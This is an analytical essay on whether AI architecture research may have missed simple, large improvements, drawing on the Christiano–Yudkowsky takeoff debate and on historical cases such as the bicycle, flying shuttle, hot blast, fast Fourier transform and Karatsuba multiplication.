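# Simple Inventions Found Late Despite Many Searchers, and What They Suggest About Undiscovered Gains in AI Architecture

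## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples, and its architecture is the layout of the computations inside it. Companies and universities pay thousands of people to find better architectures. Observers disagree about whether they could all have missed a simple change with a large benefit. Some think this is very unlikely because, with so many people looking, somebody would have tried the change by now. Others point to simple inventions, usually the bicycle, that seem to have appeared long after people could have built them, even though many people would have wanted them.

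### Architectures and compute multipliers

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a prediction of the next word in a text. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes little by little to improve the outputs. The architecture determines which operations happen, in what order, and which results feed into which later steps. Replacing one mathematical function with another in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is therefore an architectural change. Developers can also improve a network a great deal by making it bigger, for example by doubling the number of layers, or by changing its data or training procedure, but these are not changes of architecture.

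Researchers often express a gain as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computing power the old method would need to match the new one. With a multiplier of 3, a result that takes the new method one million processor-hours would take the old method three million. In an example from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

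Amodei's example uses the same multiplier at both budgets, but a real change can triple the efficiency of a small network and do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. A multiplier therefore means little unless we know the scale at which it was measured. Amodei also counts savings from running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which don't change the architecture.

### The low-hanging-fruit argument and the reply

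The case for thinking that the field has missed nothing big and simple goes like this:

1. Thousands of skilled people work on architectures, and they earn money and reputation by improving them.
2. A simple change costs little to try, since it takes a few lines to state and uses existing parts.
3. Anyone who tried a change with a large payoff would notice the payoff, and others would copy the change.
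4. With so many people trying things, it is unlikely that any particular simple change has gone untried.
5. So architecture research has probably not missed a simple change with a large payoff.

The reply starts from the historical cases:

1. Some useful and simple inventions appeared decades or more after they became feasible.
2. During the wait, many capable people were working on the problem that the invention solved.
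3. So a crowd of motivated searchers does not guarantee that a simple solution turns up soon.
4. Architecture research resembles those cases in whatever respects made the searchers miss.
5. So architecture research may well have missed a simple change with a large payoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the obvious source for the low-hanging-fruit argument, which he made as part of a larger dispute over whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argues that the change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make, so if many people want the thing, somebody will make the worse version first. In 2021 he debated this at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an abrupt change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) summarizes Christiano's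 position as being that AI companies will make any trivial change that can make their product ten times better.

That sentence doesn't account for missed discoveries, because a company can only make a change that somebody there has thought of. Christiano addressed this more directly in the debate itself. Yudkowsky had brought up an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a short step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time. He did not expect it at the leading projects, because he thought they had already made the easy improvements and that very large gains were hard to get there.

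He meant this as a matter of degree. Later in 2021 the two discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, an older program would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. This factor of four measures experience rather than computing power, but the arithmetic is the same as for a compute multiplier. Yudkowsky thought a jump of this size might refute Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been competing on that task. In his view, a jump becomes steadily less likely as more people aim at the same target, but never impossible. Alexander reports that Christiano doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, and gives it about one chance in three.

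Part of Yudkowsky's reply concerned what counts as a crowded field. Before AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, companies were spending billions on better software. Hardly any of that money went to Go, and no other team of similar size with similar hardware was building a system like AlphaGo. A field can have many researchers and still contain problems that almost nobody is working on. Yudkowsky has also argued that a simple trick can go unnoticed for twenty years. His example is the slow replacement of the sigmoid, an elementary function used in neural networks, by a simpler one, the ReLU.

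*Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, an essay on methods for making AI systems behave as intended, makes the same reply about a neighbouring subject. It warns researchers against skipping a simple idea because they assume somebody would already have noticed if it worked. But it also allows that alignment may just be at an early stage, with many easy gains left to find. The essay is therefore weak support for the same claim about architectures, where far more people have been searching for longer.

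So the low-hanging-fruit argument depends on how well the crowd's attempts cover the simple possibilities. Five thousand researchers who learned from the same textbooks and start from the same code may all try the same few hundred things. The reply depends on why earlier searchers missed simple inventions. If they missed them because they could not easily test their ideas, their situation was unlike architecture research, at least for changes whose benefits appear in small networks. The resemblance could be close if they missed them because of an assumption they all shared.

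### What a historical case has to show

A late invention bears on this dispute only if it was feasible, useful, and simple, and people were looking for it.

An invention's feasible date is the earliest one at which the knowledge, materials and tools for a useful version existed, and its lag is the time from then until the discovery. An aeroplane, for example, needs an engine with a lot of power for its weight. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Ideas Behind Their Time*, puts the arrival of such engines at about 1880 and the earliest feasible powered flight in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the lag was about fifteen years, even though people had dreamed of flying machines for centuries. Tabarrok notes that the lags of other apparently late ideas also shrank once somebody looked for the missing precursor.

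The usefulness condition applies to the version people could have built at the time. A wooden bicycle on a rutted track may not have been worth having, even though a modern one on good tarmac is. If it wasn't, nobody overlooked anything of value by failing to build it.

The requirement that people were seeking the invention rules out one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees but can do vastly more with them, which suggests that a small change in design can bring an enormous gain. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting for the ability to do science or build machines. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap because nobody had pursued that gain before. The human example does show that large gains from small changes can exist,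 but it is not evidence about a crowd of searchers, because there were none.

Yudkowsky's other examples also do poorly on this test, as one might expect, because he chose them to show that progress can be sudden. The atomic bomb was built within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission and took a huge industrial effort, so it was neither late nor simple. AlphaGo took a sizeable team and a lot of hardware. The Wright brothers' aeroplane comes closest, but Christiano's explanation was that few people were trying to build one because the first aeroplanes were worth so little.

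Christiano's examples have a different weakness. He cites smooth curves for the strength of chess programs, the performance of ships and computers, and the output of the world economy. These are some evidence that people don't often find large, simple improvements late, since the curves ought to jump when they do. But the curves reflect only improvements that somebody has found and used, not those still undiscovered.

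The last condition, simplicity, covers three properties, and an idea often has one without the others. An idea is simple to state if a few lines describe it, simple to check if a person who has it can quickly confirm that it works, and simple to find if an ordinary search would soon reach it. A safe's combination may be six digits long and take five seconds to try, but it is hard to find because there are a million possibilities. The difficulty of finding an invention is easy to miss in hindsight, because people hear about the idea that worked and not the alternatives that didn't.

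Simple improvements to an architecture can be hard to find in the same way. Suppose a network has 100 places where a designer could make one small alteration. One person can try all 100. But if the gain appears only when two particular alterations are made together, there are 4,950 pairs to try, and if it requires three, there are 161,700 triples. The right triple would still fit in a few lines. Testing it could also be expensive if the benefit appeared only in a network that costs millions of dollars to train. The low-hanging-fruit argument depends on changes that are simple to state also being easy to find and cheap to try, which will be false for some changes.

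"Late" can mean three things here. In late discovery, nobody has the idea. In late recognition, somebody has the idea and perhaps publishes it, but the people who could use it do not see its value. The standard example is the fast Fourier transform, a calculation method that mathematicians discovered more than once. In late adoption, people know the invention works but do not use it because of cost, habit or law. Alexander's account of the debate includes the example of self-driving cars that work well but go years without government permission.

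Discovery and recognition both matter for architectures, because a change worth a multiplier of 3 helps nobody while it sits unread in an old paper. Late discovery and late recognition undermine different parts of the low-hanging-fruit argument, since the first shows that a crowd can fail to try something and the second shows that it can fail to notice when somebody has. Late adoption is mostly irrelevant here, because the searchers have already found the change and recognized its value.

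### Why late inventions do not give a frequency

If history supplies a good number of cases that meet all four conditions, they would show that a crowd can miss something simple. The dispute is about how likely that is. Estimating the likelihood requires a reference class, which is the set of past cases treated as comparable to the new one, and a base rate, which is the share of those cases that have the feature in question. People can argue endlessly over which class is right (Alexander calls this "reference class tennis"), but even with the class settled, a list of late inventions does not contain the base rate.

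A list of twenty simple inventions that came decades late doesn't show how often simple inventions come late. If people sought forty and found the other twenty promptly, half were late. If they sought four thousand and found the rest promptly, one in two hundred was late. The list would be the same in both cases. Calculating the rate also requires the denominator, which is the number of inventions that could have come late, and the list leaves out those found on time because nobody writes essays about them.

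The denominator also has to come from crowded fields, where many skilled and rewarded searchers work on the same problem. If eighteen of the twenty late inventions come from trades in which a handful of people tinkered in their spare time, only the other two are evidence about crowded fields, and we have to compare those two with all the simple improvements that searchers in crowded fields found quickly.

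Even a correct base rate would not answer the question directly, because a field gets many chances to miss something and some misses last a long time. As an invented example, suppose that a large, simple improvement becomes feasible in a field once every five years on average, at random times. Nine in ten of these improvements take six months to find, and the tenth takes twenty years. The average wait is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.45 years. Multiplying by the rate of 0.2 a year gives 0.49, the average number of improvements that are feasible but unfound at any moment. The chance that there is at least one is about 39%, even though the field finds 90% of them in six months. If only one in a hundred takes twenty years, the chance falls to about 13%.

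The share of late inventions in that field suggests it was efficient, which is true for most of its inventions, but the twenty-year cases alone would suggest it was bad at finding simple ones. To estimate the chance that a large, simple gain is still undiscovered today, we need to know what share of improvements come late, how late they come, and how often new ones become feasible. Striking stories can help us estimate how late they come, but not the other two quantities.

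## Simple devices that arrived long after they could be built

Almost any discussion of late inventions mentions the bicycle, the flying shuttle and the wheeled suitcase. The stethoscope and the hot blast, which preheated the air blown into iron furnaces, come up less often but look just as overdue. Each of the five takes only a few lines to describe. But most of them look much less late once we consider what a useful version needed and who was trying to make one.

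### The bicycle

The bicycle is a simple machine that seems to need no science or brilliant insight, yet its modern form dates from the 1880s. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, began *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (2019) with this puzzle.

People had wanted a human-powered vehicle for centuries. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage whose driver pulled on a loop of rope geared to the wheels. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam challenged his readers to design a carriage powered by its riders, and printed a design in which one person steered while another stepped on treadles. A few such carriages ran. One reached six miles an hour in 1774, and Jean-Pierre Blanchard built one that travelled a dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. They were presumably too big and heavy to be practical.

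Karl von Drais, a forester in the German state of Baden, also started with four wheels, in 1813. In 1817 he tried two wheels in line, with a seat between them and a front wheel that steered. The rider pushed against the ground with his feet. Drais covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His machine became a fad in 1818 and 1819 but then lost popularity, partly because riders got hurt and annoyed pedestrians.

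French makers were selling bicycles with pedals on the front wheel by the late 1860s. Each turn of the pedals moved the bicycle forward by one circumference of the wheel, so makers used bigger wheels to increase speed. By the 1870s front wheels measured up to 1.5 metres across, which moved the bicycle 4.7 metres per turn but made falls dangerous. With a chain that turns the wheel three times for each turn of the pedals, a 70-centimetre wheel moves the bicycle 6.6 metres. John Kemp Starley and William Sutton sold a chain-driven bicycle like this from 1885, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyres followed in 1888.

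Crawford doubted several of the usual explanations for the bicycle's late arrival. Bad roads seemed an unlikely cause, because people did ride on dirt roads, and the roads improved only after cyclists asked for better ones. Competition from horses was also a weak explanation, since horses cost more to buy and keep. Better metalworking probably mattered for a bicycle that would sell, but he thought inventors could have experimented with a wooden frame and a belt. He couldn't say why they had spent centuries copying the horse and carriage when the horse and rider was the better model. His deepest explanation was that societies had been too poor to support many inventors or buyers, and that few people thought of inventing at all.

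On that account, the bicycle is a good example of a shared blind spot. All the searchers made the same assumption, so adding more of them would not have helped. But the case weakened after Crawford published it. On his blog, The Roots of Progress, he lists inventions that seem to have come late, and he added a note to the bicycle's entry after readers told him that manufacturing deserved more weight. One of them, Nick Szabo, pointed out that a bicycle needs bearings to reduce friction, and that even Drais's mostly wooden machine apparently had brass ones. In a later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford wrote that the bicycle no longer surprises him. He now thinks materials, manufacturing and market size explain its timing fairly well.

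The bearings suggest that a village carpenter probably couldn't have built a machine that rolled freely, but they can't settle the matter alone, since clockmakers had been working brass for centuries before 1817. The public's reaction seems to be stronger evidence. Europeans tried Drais's machine for two years and mostly gave it up, so people in 1600 probably lost little by not having it. The bicycle that people kept riding needed light wheels, rubber tyres and a good, cheap chain. Makers were using wire-spoked wheels and solid rubber tyres by about 1870, and Hans Renold patented his roller chain in Manchester in 1880, so the lag for the 1885 machine was between five and fifteen years. IEEE Spectrum still counts it as a late invention because it came decades after the far more complicated locomotive, but that comparison is weak because a locomotive could be heavy and expensive and still pay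 for itself.

It remains puzzling that the idea of putting two wheels in line came so late. Only a handful of people, spread over four centuries, are known to have worked on the problem before Drais.

### The flying shuttle

On a loom, the warp threads run away from the weaver. Pedals lift every other warp thread, and the weaver sends a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, the weft, through the gap. The pedals then swap the raised and lowered threads, and the shuttle goes back. Before 1733, an English weaver threw the shuttle with one hand and caught it with the other, so a weaver working alone could make cloth only as wide as they could reach. Broadcloth took two weavers, one on each side.

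John Kay, a Lancashire maker of loom parts, added to the loom a smooth board for the shuttle to run along, a box at each end to catch it, and a string with a handle. A jerk on the string shot the shuttle from one box to the other. One person could now weave broadcloth alone, with a hand free for the rest of the work.

John Kay's flying shuttle is the economic historian Anton Howes's favourite example of a late invention in *Is innovation in human nature*. Howes writes that Kay added only some wood and some string. The device needed no new science and, in Howes's view, no special skill. There was also demand for it, because wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Howes quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that weavers had thrown the ordinary shuttle for five thousand years without anybody speeding up the operation.

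Howes says that the flying shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, that competitors pirated the patent, and that angry weavers threatened Kay's property and his life. He stresses that Kay went ahead anyway. If these obstacles still existed in 1733, their removal can't explain why the invention came then. The Roots of Progress goes further than Howes's essay when it summarizes him as finding no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to an earlier shuttle.

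Textile historians give several reasons to doubt parts of this story. The lag was certainly shorter than five thousand years, because throwing a shuttle requires a loom with pedals, which opens the warp wide enough for the shuttle to pass through. Elizabeth Barber, in *Boat shuttle*, places the invention of that loom in China under the Han dynasties, between 206 BC and AD 220. For Europe, Epstein (1998), in *Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change*, cites a pedal loom in late eleventh-century Flanders. Kay's device could hardly have been useful in Europe before then, so the lag there was about 650 years at most, which is still very long.

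Weavers were also finding other improvements, some of them large, while they missed this one. Epstein reports an estimate that productivity in weaving fine woollens rose by more than 300% between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. Ribbon makers had a loom up to eight times as productive as the ordinary hand loom. The authorities in Danzig suppressed it around 1579, but an inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and it reached London about ten years later.

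Kay may not have been the only person to think of the flying shuttle. In 1732, a year before his patent, French state inspectors in Languedoc opposed a device that Epstein's source calls remarkably similar. We know about it because they objected. Craftsmen generally kept their improvements secret, and records often mention them only after somebody leaked them, so other weavers may have built something similar and left no trace. If so, part of the 650-year delay was a failure to adopt or spread the idea, and legal barriers did more harm than Howes allows. One French case is thin evidence for this, but it weakens the claim that nobody had thought of the device earlier.

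Kay already had some of the skills needed to build a prototype, according to Patrick O'Brien's *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* (2019). He had also sold an improved loom part around England and patented a machine for twisting yarn before he turned to the shuttle. Even so, the woollen manufacturers of his home town doubted that the first version was sturdy enough, and he spent two more years improving it.

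The shuttle raised a weaver's output by less than the doubling that popular accounts often claim. *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, a 2005 conference draft by O'Brien, puts the gain at 30% for broadcloth, after further development, and between 10% and 17% for narrower cloths. O'Brien also thinks that for years the shuttle's main advantage on narrow cloth was a smoother and better product. A 30% gain in a country's largest industry is valuable, but weavers could overlook it more easily than a tenfold gain.

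Howes's explanation is that few people were looking for improvements. At a conference he attended, everyone wore a name tag that kept flipping over to its blank side, and only one of several hundred people thought to write their name on the back. He thinks most weavers were like the other attendees, because they had never met an innovator and it never occurred to them to become one. If he is right, the millions of weavers used the shuttle without searching for a better one, and we can learn little from their failure about a field full of people whose job is to improve things.

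Some weavers must have been tinkering, or weaving would not have improved as it did, but they were often trying to do something other than save labour. Epstein reports that between 1660 and 1799, judging by patents, fewer than 20% of English innovations aimed to save labour, while more than 60% aimed to save capital or improve quality. Poorer craftsmen had good reason to avoid labour-saving devices, since their skill was most of what they owned. The flying shuttle probably did have searchers. We can't say how many, but "millions of skilled workmen" is surely too high.

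### Wheeled luggage

Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, had the idea of a rolling suitcase in 1970 after dragging two heavy bags through an airport, and received a patent in 1972. His suitcase had four small wheels and a pull strap. In 1987 Robert Plath, an airline pilot, built the version now in general use, which has two wheels and a stiff handle that lets the bag roll upright. He sold it first to flight crews, and passengers who saw the bags in airports wanted them too. Wheeled cases became common in the 1990s.

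Two American patents for wheeled luggage came before Sadow, one for a trunk in 1887 and one for a suitcase in 1945, but neither led to a successful product. So the delay between 1887 and 1970 was mainly in recognizing or adopting the idea, rather than in thinking of it.

One explanation is that porters at railway stations moved travellers' heavy luggage on trolleys. Another is that early airports were small, with a short walk from the kerb to the counter, whereas by 1970 far more people were flying and walking long distances through terminals. In his patent application, Sadow gave the difficulty of handling baggage in air travel as the reason for his invention. He also blamed attitudes. Several department stores turned him down before Macy's agreed to sell the case, and he recalled a belief that men would be too proud to wheel a bag and would carry their wives' bags as well.

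Porters and small airports can explain why the early patents failed, and pride can explain some of the stores' refusals in 1970. The seventeen years between Sadow's strap and Plath's handle are harder to explain, because by then demand was plain and manufacturers were competing to sell luggage. A small wheeled case with a stiff handle would have been useful, and people already knew enough to build one.

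Crawford doesn't think the late arrival of wheeled suitcases needs much explaining, because they are a niche product without a billion-dollar market. That description fits 1950 better than the 1980s. He also still lists wheeled luggage among the late inventions that could use a more convincing analysis.

### The stethoscope and the hot blast

In 1816, René Laennec, a physician at the Necker hospital in Paris, needed to examine a young woman's heart but thought it improper to put his ear to her chest. He rolled some paper into a tube, listened through it, and heard the heart more clearly than he ever had with his ear against a patient's chest. He then made wooden tubes and published his findings in 1819. Physicians across Europe took up the stethoscope over the next couple of decades.

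Laennec's first stethoscope, made in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper that anybody could have made centuries earlier. Physicians had put their ears to patients' chests since antiquity, and Robert Hooke had suggested in the seventeenth century that the sounds of the organs might reveal disease. But a sound in the chest is useful to a doctor only if he knows which disease produces it. Laennec learned this by listening to patients on large wards and then examining the bodies of those who died, a combination that Paris hospitals began to offer routinely only in the 1790s. If we count from when doctors could readily learn what the sounds meant, the lag is about twenty years. Few people were looking for such a device anyway, because most physicians at the time relied on what patients told them and seldom did close physical examinations.

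The hot blast is a better case. A blast furnace makes iron by burning fuel with the ore while a machine blows air in near the bottom. Until 1828 the air went in cold, and some of the fuel was used up heating it. James Beaumont Neilson, the manager of Glasgow's gasworks, patented heating the air first, in a separate vessel over a separate fire. At the Clyde Ironworks, where he tried it, making a ton of iron took about eight tons of coal in 1829, a little over five in 1830 and about two and a quarter in 1833. Part of the later saving came from burning raw coal instead of coke, which the hotter furnace made possible. Nearly all the Scottish ironworks had adopted the hot blast by the mid-1830s.

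An ironworks of the 1780s already had the powerful blowing engine, iron pipes and fire needed for Neilson's hot blast, so the lag was about fifty years. Early heaters wore out quickly, but Neilson had to solve that problem with materials much like those of his predecessors. Britain had a couple of hundred blast furnaces by the 1820s. Their owners competed on cost and were looking for ways to burn less fuel, which was among their largest expenses.

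Ironmasters missed the hot blast because they believed that cold air was better for furnaces. They had noticed that furnaces worked better in winter, and some even took trouble to keep the air cool. They were right about winter, but the improvement probably came from the air being drier. Neilson came from another trade and did not share their belief. He started thinking about the problem when an ironmaster consulted him about a furnace that stood half a mile from its blowing engine. He then had difficulty persuading owners to let him experiment, since a furnace runs day and night and a bad trial could be expensive. The belief had gone untested because nobody wanted to risk a furnace on a change they expected to make things worse.

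### How long an invention should take

Crawford's change of mind about the bicycle was part of a more general view, which he sets out in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*. He argues that a delay is interesting only if it is longer than we should expect, and that we should measure it from when the invention was technically possible and had a market. Technical possibility covers the science, components, materials and means of manufacture, while having a market means that somebody will pay what the invention costs. A prototype that constantly breaks down doesn't meet these conditions, because an invention must solve the whole problem in practice.

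Even then, there is a wait while somebody gets the idea, becomes free to work on it, finds money and help, and gets through the failures. Crawford expects the wait to depend on the amount of research effort, how quickly researchers hear of each other's work, the size of the market, and whether the invention is taboo. Because effort and communication have grown enormously, he considers waits of centuries normal before about 1700, decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a few years recently. He isn't surprised by the fifty-odd years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, or by the decade or more between the discovery of penicillin in mould and its development into a drug. He could not immediately think of any gap that this account fails to explain.

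A reader commenting on the essay objected that social and cultural restrictions can explain any delay, so the account doesn't seem falsifiable.

Crawford's own examples suggest that the objection is right about some parts of the account and wrong about others. He used to be surprised that navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s. Then Howes pointed out that sailors need telescopes to read flags at a distance, which makes the feasible date much later. That explanation could have been proved wrong by checking when ships carried telescopes. Calling wheeled luggage a niche product is harder to test, because the judgement is made after the fact and there is no set figure for how long a niche product should take to appear. The ranges have the same weakness. They come from the history they are supposed to explain, and they are so wide that even 650 years for the flying shuttle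 counts as ordinary. A fair test would fix the expected wait in advance and apply it to inventions that nobody had picked for being late, perhaps starting from a broad list like the 166 that Brian Potter has dated.

If Crawford's account is roughly right, it favours the low-hanging-fruit argument. Architecture research has a great deal of effort, very fast communication, an enormous market and no taboo, so simple improvements should be found soon after they become possible. Crawford had already written in 2019 that gaps of several decades no longer occur, or are at least much rarer. But his four factors leave out something he had noticed himself, that the carriage builders all started from the same wrong model, and more effort shortens the wait only if some of it goes into trying a different one.

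### The cases that remain

The dates below are approximate, and the feasible dates are the least certain, because they depend on what we count as a useful version.

| Device | Feasible date | First version | Wide use | Searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle with chain drive | 1870–1880 | 1885 | 1890s | Many by the 1880s |
| Two wheels in line, no pedals | Unclear | 1817 | A fad in 1818–19 | A handful over four centuries |
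| Flying shuttle | About 1100 in Europe | 1733, perhaps 1732 | From the 1750s | Some, number unknown |
| Wheeled suitcase | By 1887; useful to many from the 1960s | Patents of 1887 and 1945; on sale from 1970 | 1990s | Few before 1970 |
| Stethoscope | 1790s | 1816 | 1820s–1830s | Few |
| Hot blast | About 1780 | 1828 | 1830s in Scotland | A couple of hundred furnaces and their owners |

The hot blast meets all four conditions. The flying shuttle was feasible, useful and simple for centuries, but it meets the fourth condition only if enough of the people who improved looms in that time wanted a faster shuttle. The bicycle either came promptly or was hardly worth having, depending on the version. The stethoscope had to wait for medical knowledge and then came fairly soon. The strongest evidence that wheeled luggage came late is the seventeen years between Sadow's strap and Plath's handle,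 a modest lag in a small industry.

Only one of the five devices clearly had many searchers during a long lag. Those searchers were ironmasters, the owners and managers of only a couple of hundred furnaces, who had no laboratories and could not test an idea without risking their output. Architecture researchers are far more numerous and can try most changes on a small network first. But the ironmasters all drew the same false conclusion from a true observation, and another hundred ironmasters would probably have drawn it too.

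## Algorithms and codes discovered more than once

Algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for calculating something, are a closer comparison for neural network architectures than looms or bicycles are, because they are easier to test. An ironmaster who wanted to try hot air had to risk a furnace, but anybody with an idea for a faster calculation can try it with a pencil or, since about 1950, on a computer, and count the steps it saves. People who discover algorithms also tend to write them down, so historians can sometimes tell whether nobody had an idea or somebody had it and others ignored it.

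### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a series of measurements, such as the air pressure at a microphone recorded at regular intervals. From N measurements, it calculates the strengths of N frequencies. The direct method finds each strength by multiplying each measurement by a certain number and adding up the results, so it takes N² operations, counting one multiplication and one addition together as one operation.

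The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, gets the same results by splitting the measurements in two:

1. Put the even-numbered measurements in one group and the odd-numbered ones in another.
2. Transform each group separately. Call the results for frequency k E(k) and O(k).
3. Combine them. At frequency k, the full transform is E(k) + wᵏO(k), where w is a fixed complex number that allows for the odd-numbered measurements coming one moment later. At frequency k + N/2, it is E(k) − wᵏO(k).

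Each product wᵏO(k) serves two frequencies, so the third step takes only about N operations.

With 1,024 measurements, the direct method takes 1,024², or 1,048,576, operations. Splitting once leaves two transforms of 512 measurements, which together take 524,288 operations, plus about 1,024 to combine the results. But we can split each half again, and after ten rounds only single measurements remain, which need no work. Each round takes about 1,024 operations, so the FFT takes about 10,240 in total, roughly a hundredth of what the direct method needs. For N measurements, the total is about N log₂ N, where log₂ N is the number of times we can halve N before reaching 1.

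*The Fast Fourier Transform and Its Applications* (Cooley, Lewis and Welch, 1969) describes a test on 2,048 readings from an Alaskan earthquake. A conventional program took 1,567.8 seconds and the FFT took 2.4, which made it about 650 times faster. The difference in operation counts explains a factor of only about 190, so the conventional program must have been slow for other reasons too.

James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT) in April 1965, and many readers thought it was new. *Gauss and the History of the Fast Fourier Transform* (Heideman, Johnson and Burrus, 1984) traced it back to a treatise that Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in about 1805 to calculate the orbits of asteroids from evenly spaced observations. His method worked for any number of observations that can be factored. With 12 observations, for instance, he could use groups of 3 and 4 and do about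 12 × (3 + 4) = 84 operations instead of 12² = 144. Gauss never published the treatise. It appeared in his collected works in 1866, written in a Latin that Cooley could not read.

Heideman and his colleagues also found partial versions from the nineteenth century, each for particular numbers of measurements. Francesco Carlini had one in 1828 for barometer readings, Archibald Smith in 1846 for correcting ships' compasses, and J. D. Everett in 1860 for underground temperatures. Carl Runge and Hermann König put the splitting step in a 1924 textbook, and Karl Stumpff included it in his handbooks of the 1930s. People who computed Fourier transforms read these books, but the splitting step filled only a few pages.

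The physicists Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published it again in 1942, for work on X-rays. Cooley first assumed that Lanczos had taken the idea from Runge, but later concluded that Lanczos had found it himself (*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, 1987). Danielson and Lanczos reported that a calculation by hand took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. If the time had grown with the square of the number of coefficients, 64 would have taken 640 minutes. So their method saved more than eight hours, but Lanczos treated it as a convenience. He remarked that one could apply the reduction "twice or three times" if desired, and he gave it only a few words and a footnote in his 1956 textbook.

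The lack of computers explains most of the 160 years between Gauss and Cooley. Cooley and colleagues point out that Runge and Stumpff mainly taught a different shortcut, which used the symmetry of sine waves to cut the N² operations for N measurements by a factor of 4 or 8. At a factor of 4, the symmetry method and the FFT both need 64 operations for 16 measurements. For 1,024 measurements, the symmetry method needs 262,144 and the FFT about 10,240, but hardly anybody did a transform of that size by hand, so people lost little by ignoring the FFT.

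That excuse no longer applied once scientists began to use electronic computers in the early 1950s. By the 1960s they were spending hundreds of hours of computer time on Fourier transforms with N² methods, because programmers had copied the methods that worked best by hand. Tukey himself had avoided large transforms because they took so much computation. In 1953 Cooley programmed a method for him that estimated the strengths of frequencies without them.

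Several people did know a fast method during those years. L. H. Thomas, a physicist, needed a large transform in 1948, found Stumpff's book in the library and worked out a generalization, which he published only in 1963. The statistician I. J. Good published a similar method in 1958. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographer, programmed the method from the 1942 paper but told Cooley he had not published it because he only wanted to analyse his data. Cooley called this a failure of communication. Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, derived an FFT at about the same time as Cooley because somebody asked him for one. Cooley had heard of other discoveries and was sure there were more.

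Even Cooley did not recognize the algorithm's importance at first. Tukey had explained the idea to Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. According to *The FFT* (Rockmore, 1999), Garwin wanted it for detecting Soviet nuclear tests using distant seismometers, but told Cooley it was for a problem about helium crystals. Cooley gave priority to his own research until Garwin had telephoned him and his manager several times. Garwin then promoted the program through his many contacts, and IBM bought full-page advertisements in *Scientific American*.

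The need for large transforms was also growing quickly by then. New converters could turn a changing voltage into 300,000 numbers a second, which gave scientists long series to analyse. Cook's *The Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) and big data* relays Cooley's remark that very few people before 1965 had considered data sets large enough to make the growth rate of the work interesting. This shortens the useful lag further, perhaps to less than the dozen years for which people had had computers. But the hundreds of wasted hours show that some scientists already needed a faster method, and one was in their libraries.

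### Karatsuba multiplication

In about 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, conjectured that nobody could multiply two n-digit numbers in fundamentally fewer than n² steps. He was making the low-hanging-fruit argument. According to The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?*, he reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would surely have discovered a shortcut.

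At school we multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 47 × 62 this takes four products:

- 4 × 6 = 24, which counts hundreds
- 4 × 2 = 8 and 7 × 6 = 42, which count tens and add up to 50
- 7 × 2 = 14, which counts units

The answer is 2,400 + 500 + 14 = 2,914. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Moscow, noticed that we can get the 50 without working out the 8 and the 42, so we need only three products instead of four. We subtract the digits within each number and multiply the differences: (7 − 4) × (6 − 2) = 12. Adding the two products we already have gives 12 + 24 + 14 = 50. This works for any digits because (b − a)(c − d) + ac + bd always equals ad + bc.

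For longer numbers, a, b, c and d stand for blocks of digits instead of single digits. A four-digit multiplication becomes three two-digit ones, and each of those becomes three one-digit ones, so it takes 9 products instead of 16. Each doubling of the length triples the number of products, whereas the school method quadruples it. Multiplying two numbers of n = 2ᵐ digits therefore takes 3ᵐ products. Since m = log₂ n, this equals n raised to the power log₂ 3, or about n^1.585. The method also needs extra additions, but these grow slowly enough to leave the exponent unchanged.

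The saving from both the FFT and Karatsuba's method depends on the size of the problem. The figures for Karatsuba's method count only one-digit multiplications.

| Size of the problem | Direct method | FFT | Saving | Karatsuba | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 24 | 2.7 times | 27 | 2.4 times |
| 64 | 4,096 | 384 | 11 times | 729 | 5.6 times |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 10,240 | 102 times | 59,049 | 18 times |

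Kolmogorov presented his conjecture at a seminar in the autumn of 1960. Karatsuba recalled, in an account in the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, that he disproved it less than a week after he began to think about it. He had been trying to prove it by relating the work needed to multiply long numbers to the work needed for numbers half as long, and the relation he found turned out to be a faster method. Kolmogorov was very agitated when he heard, explained the method at the next meeting, and ended the seminar.

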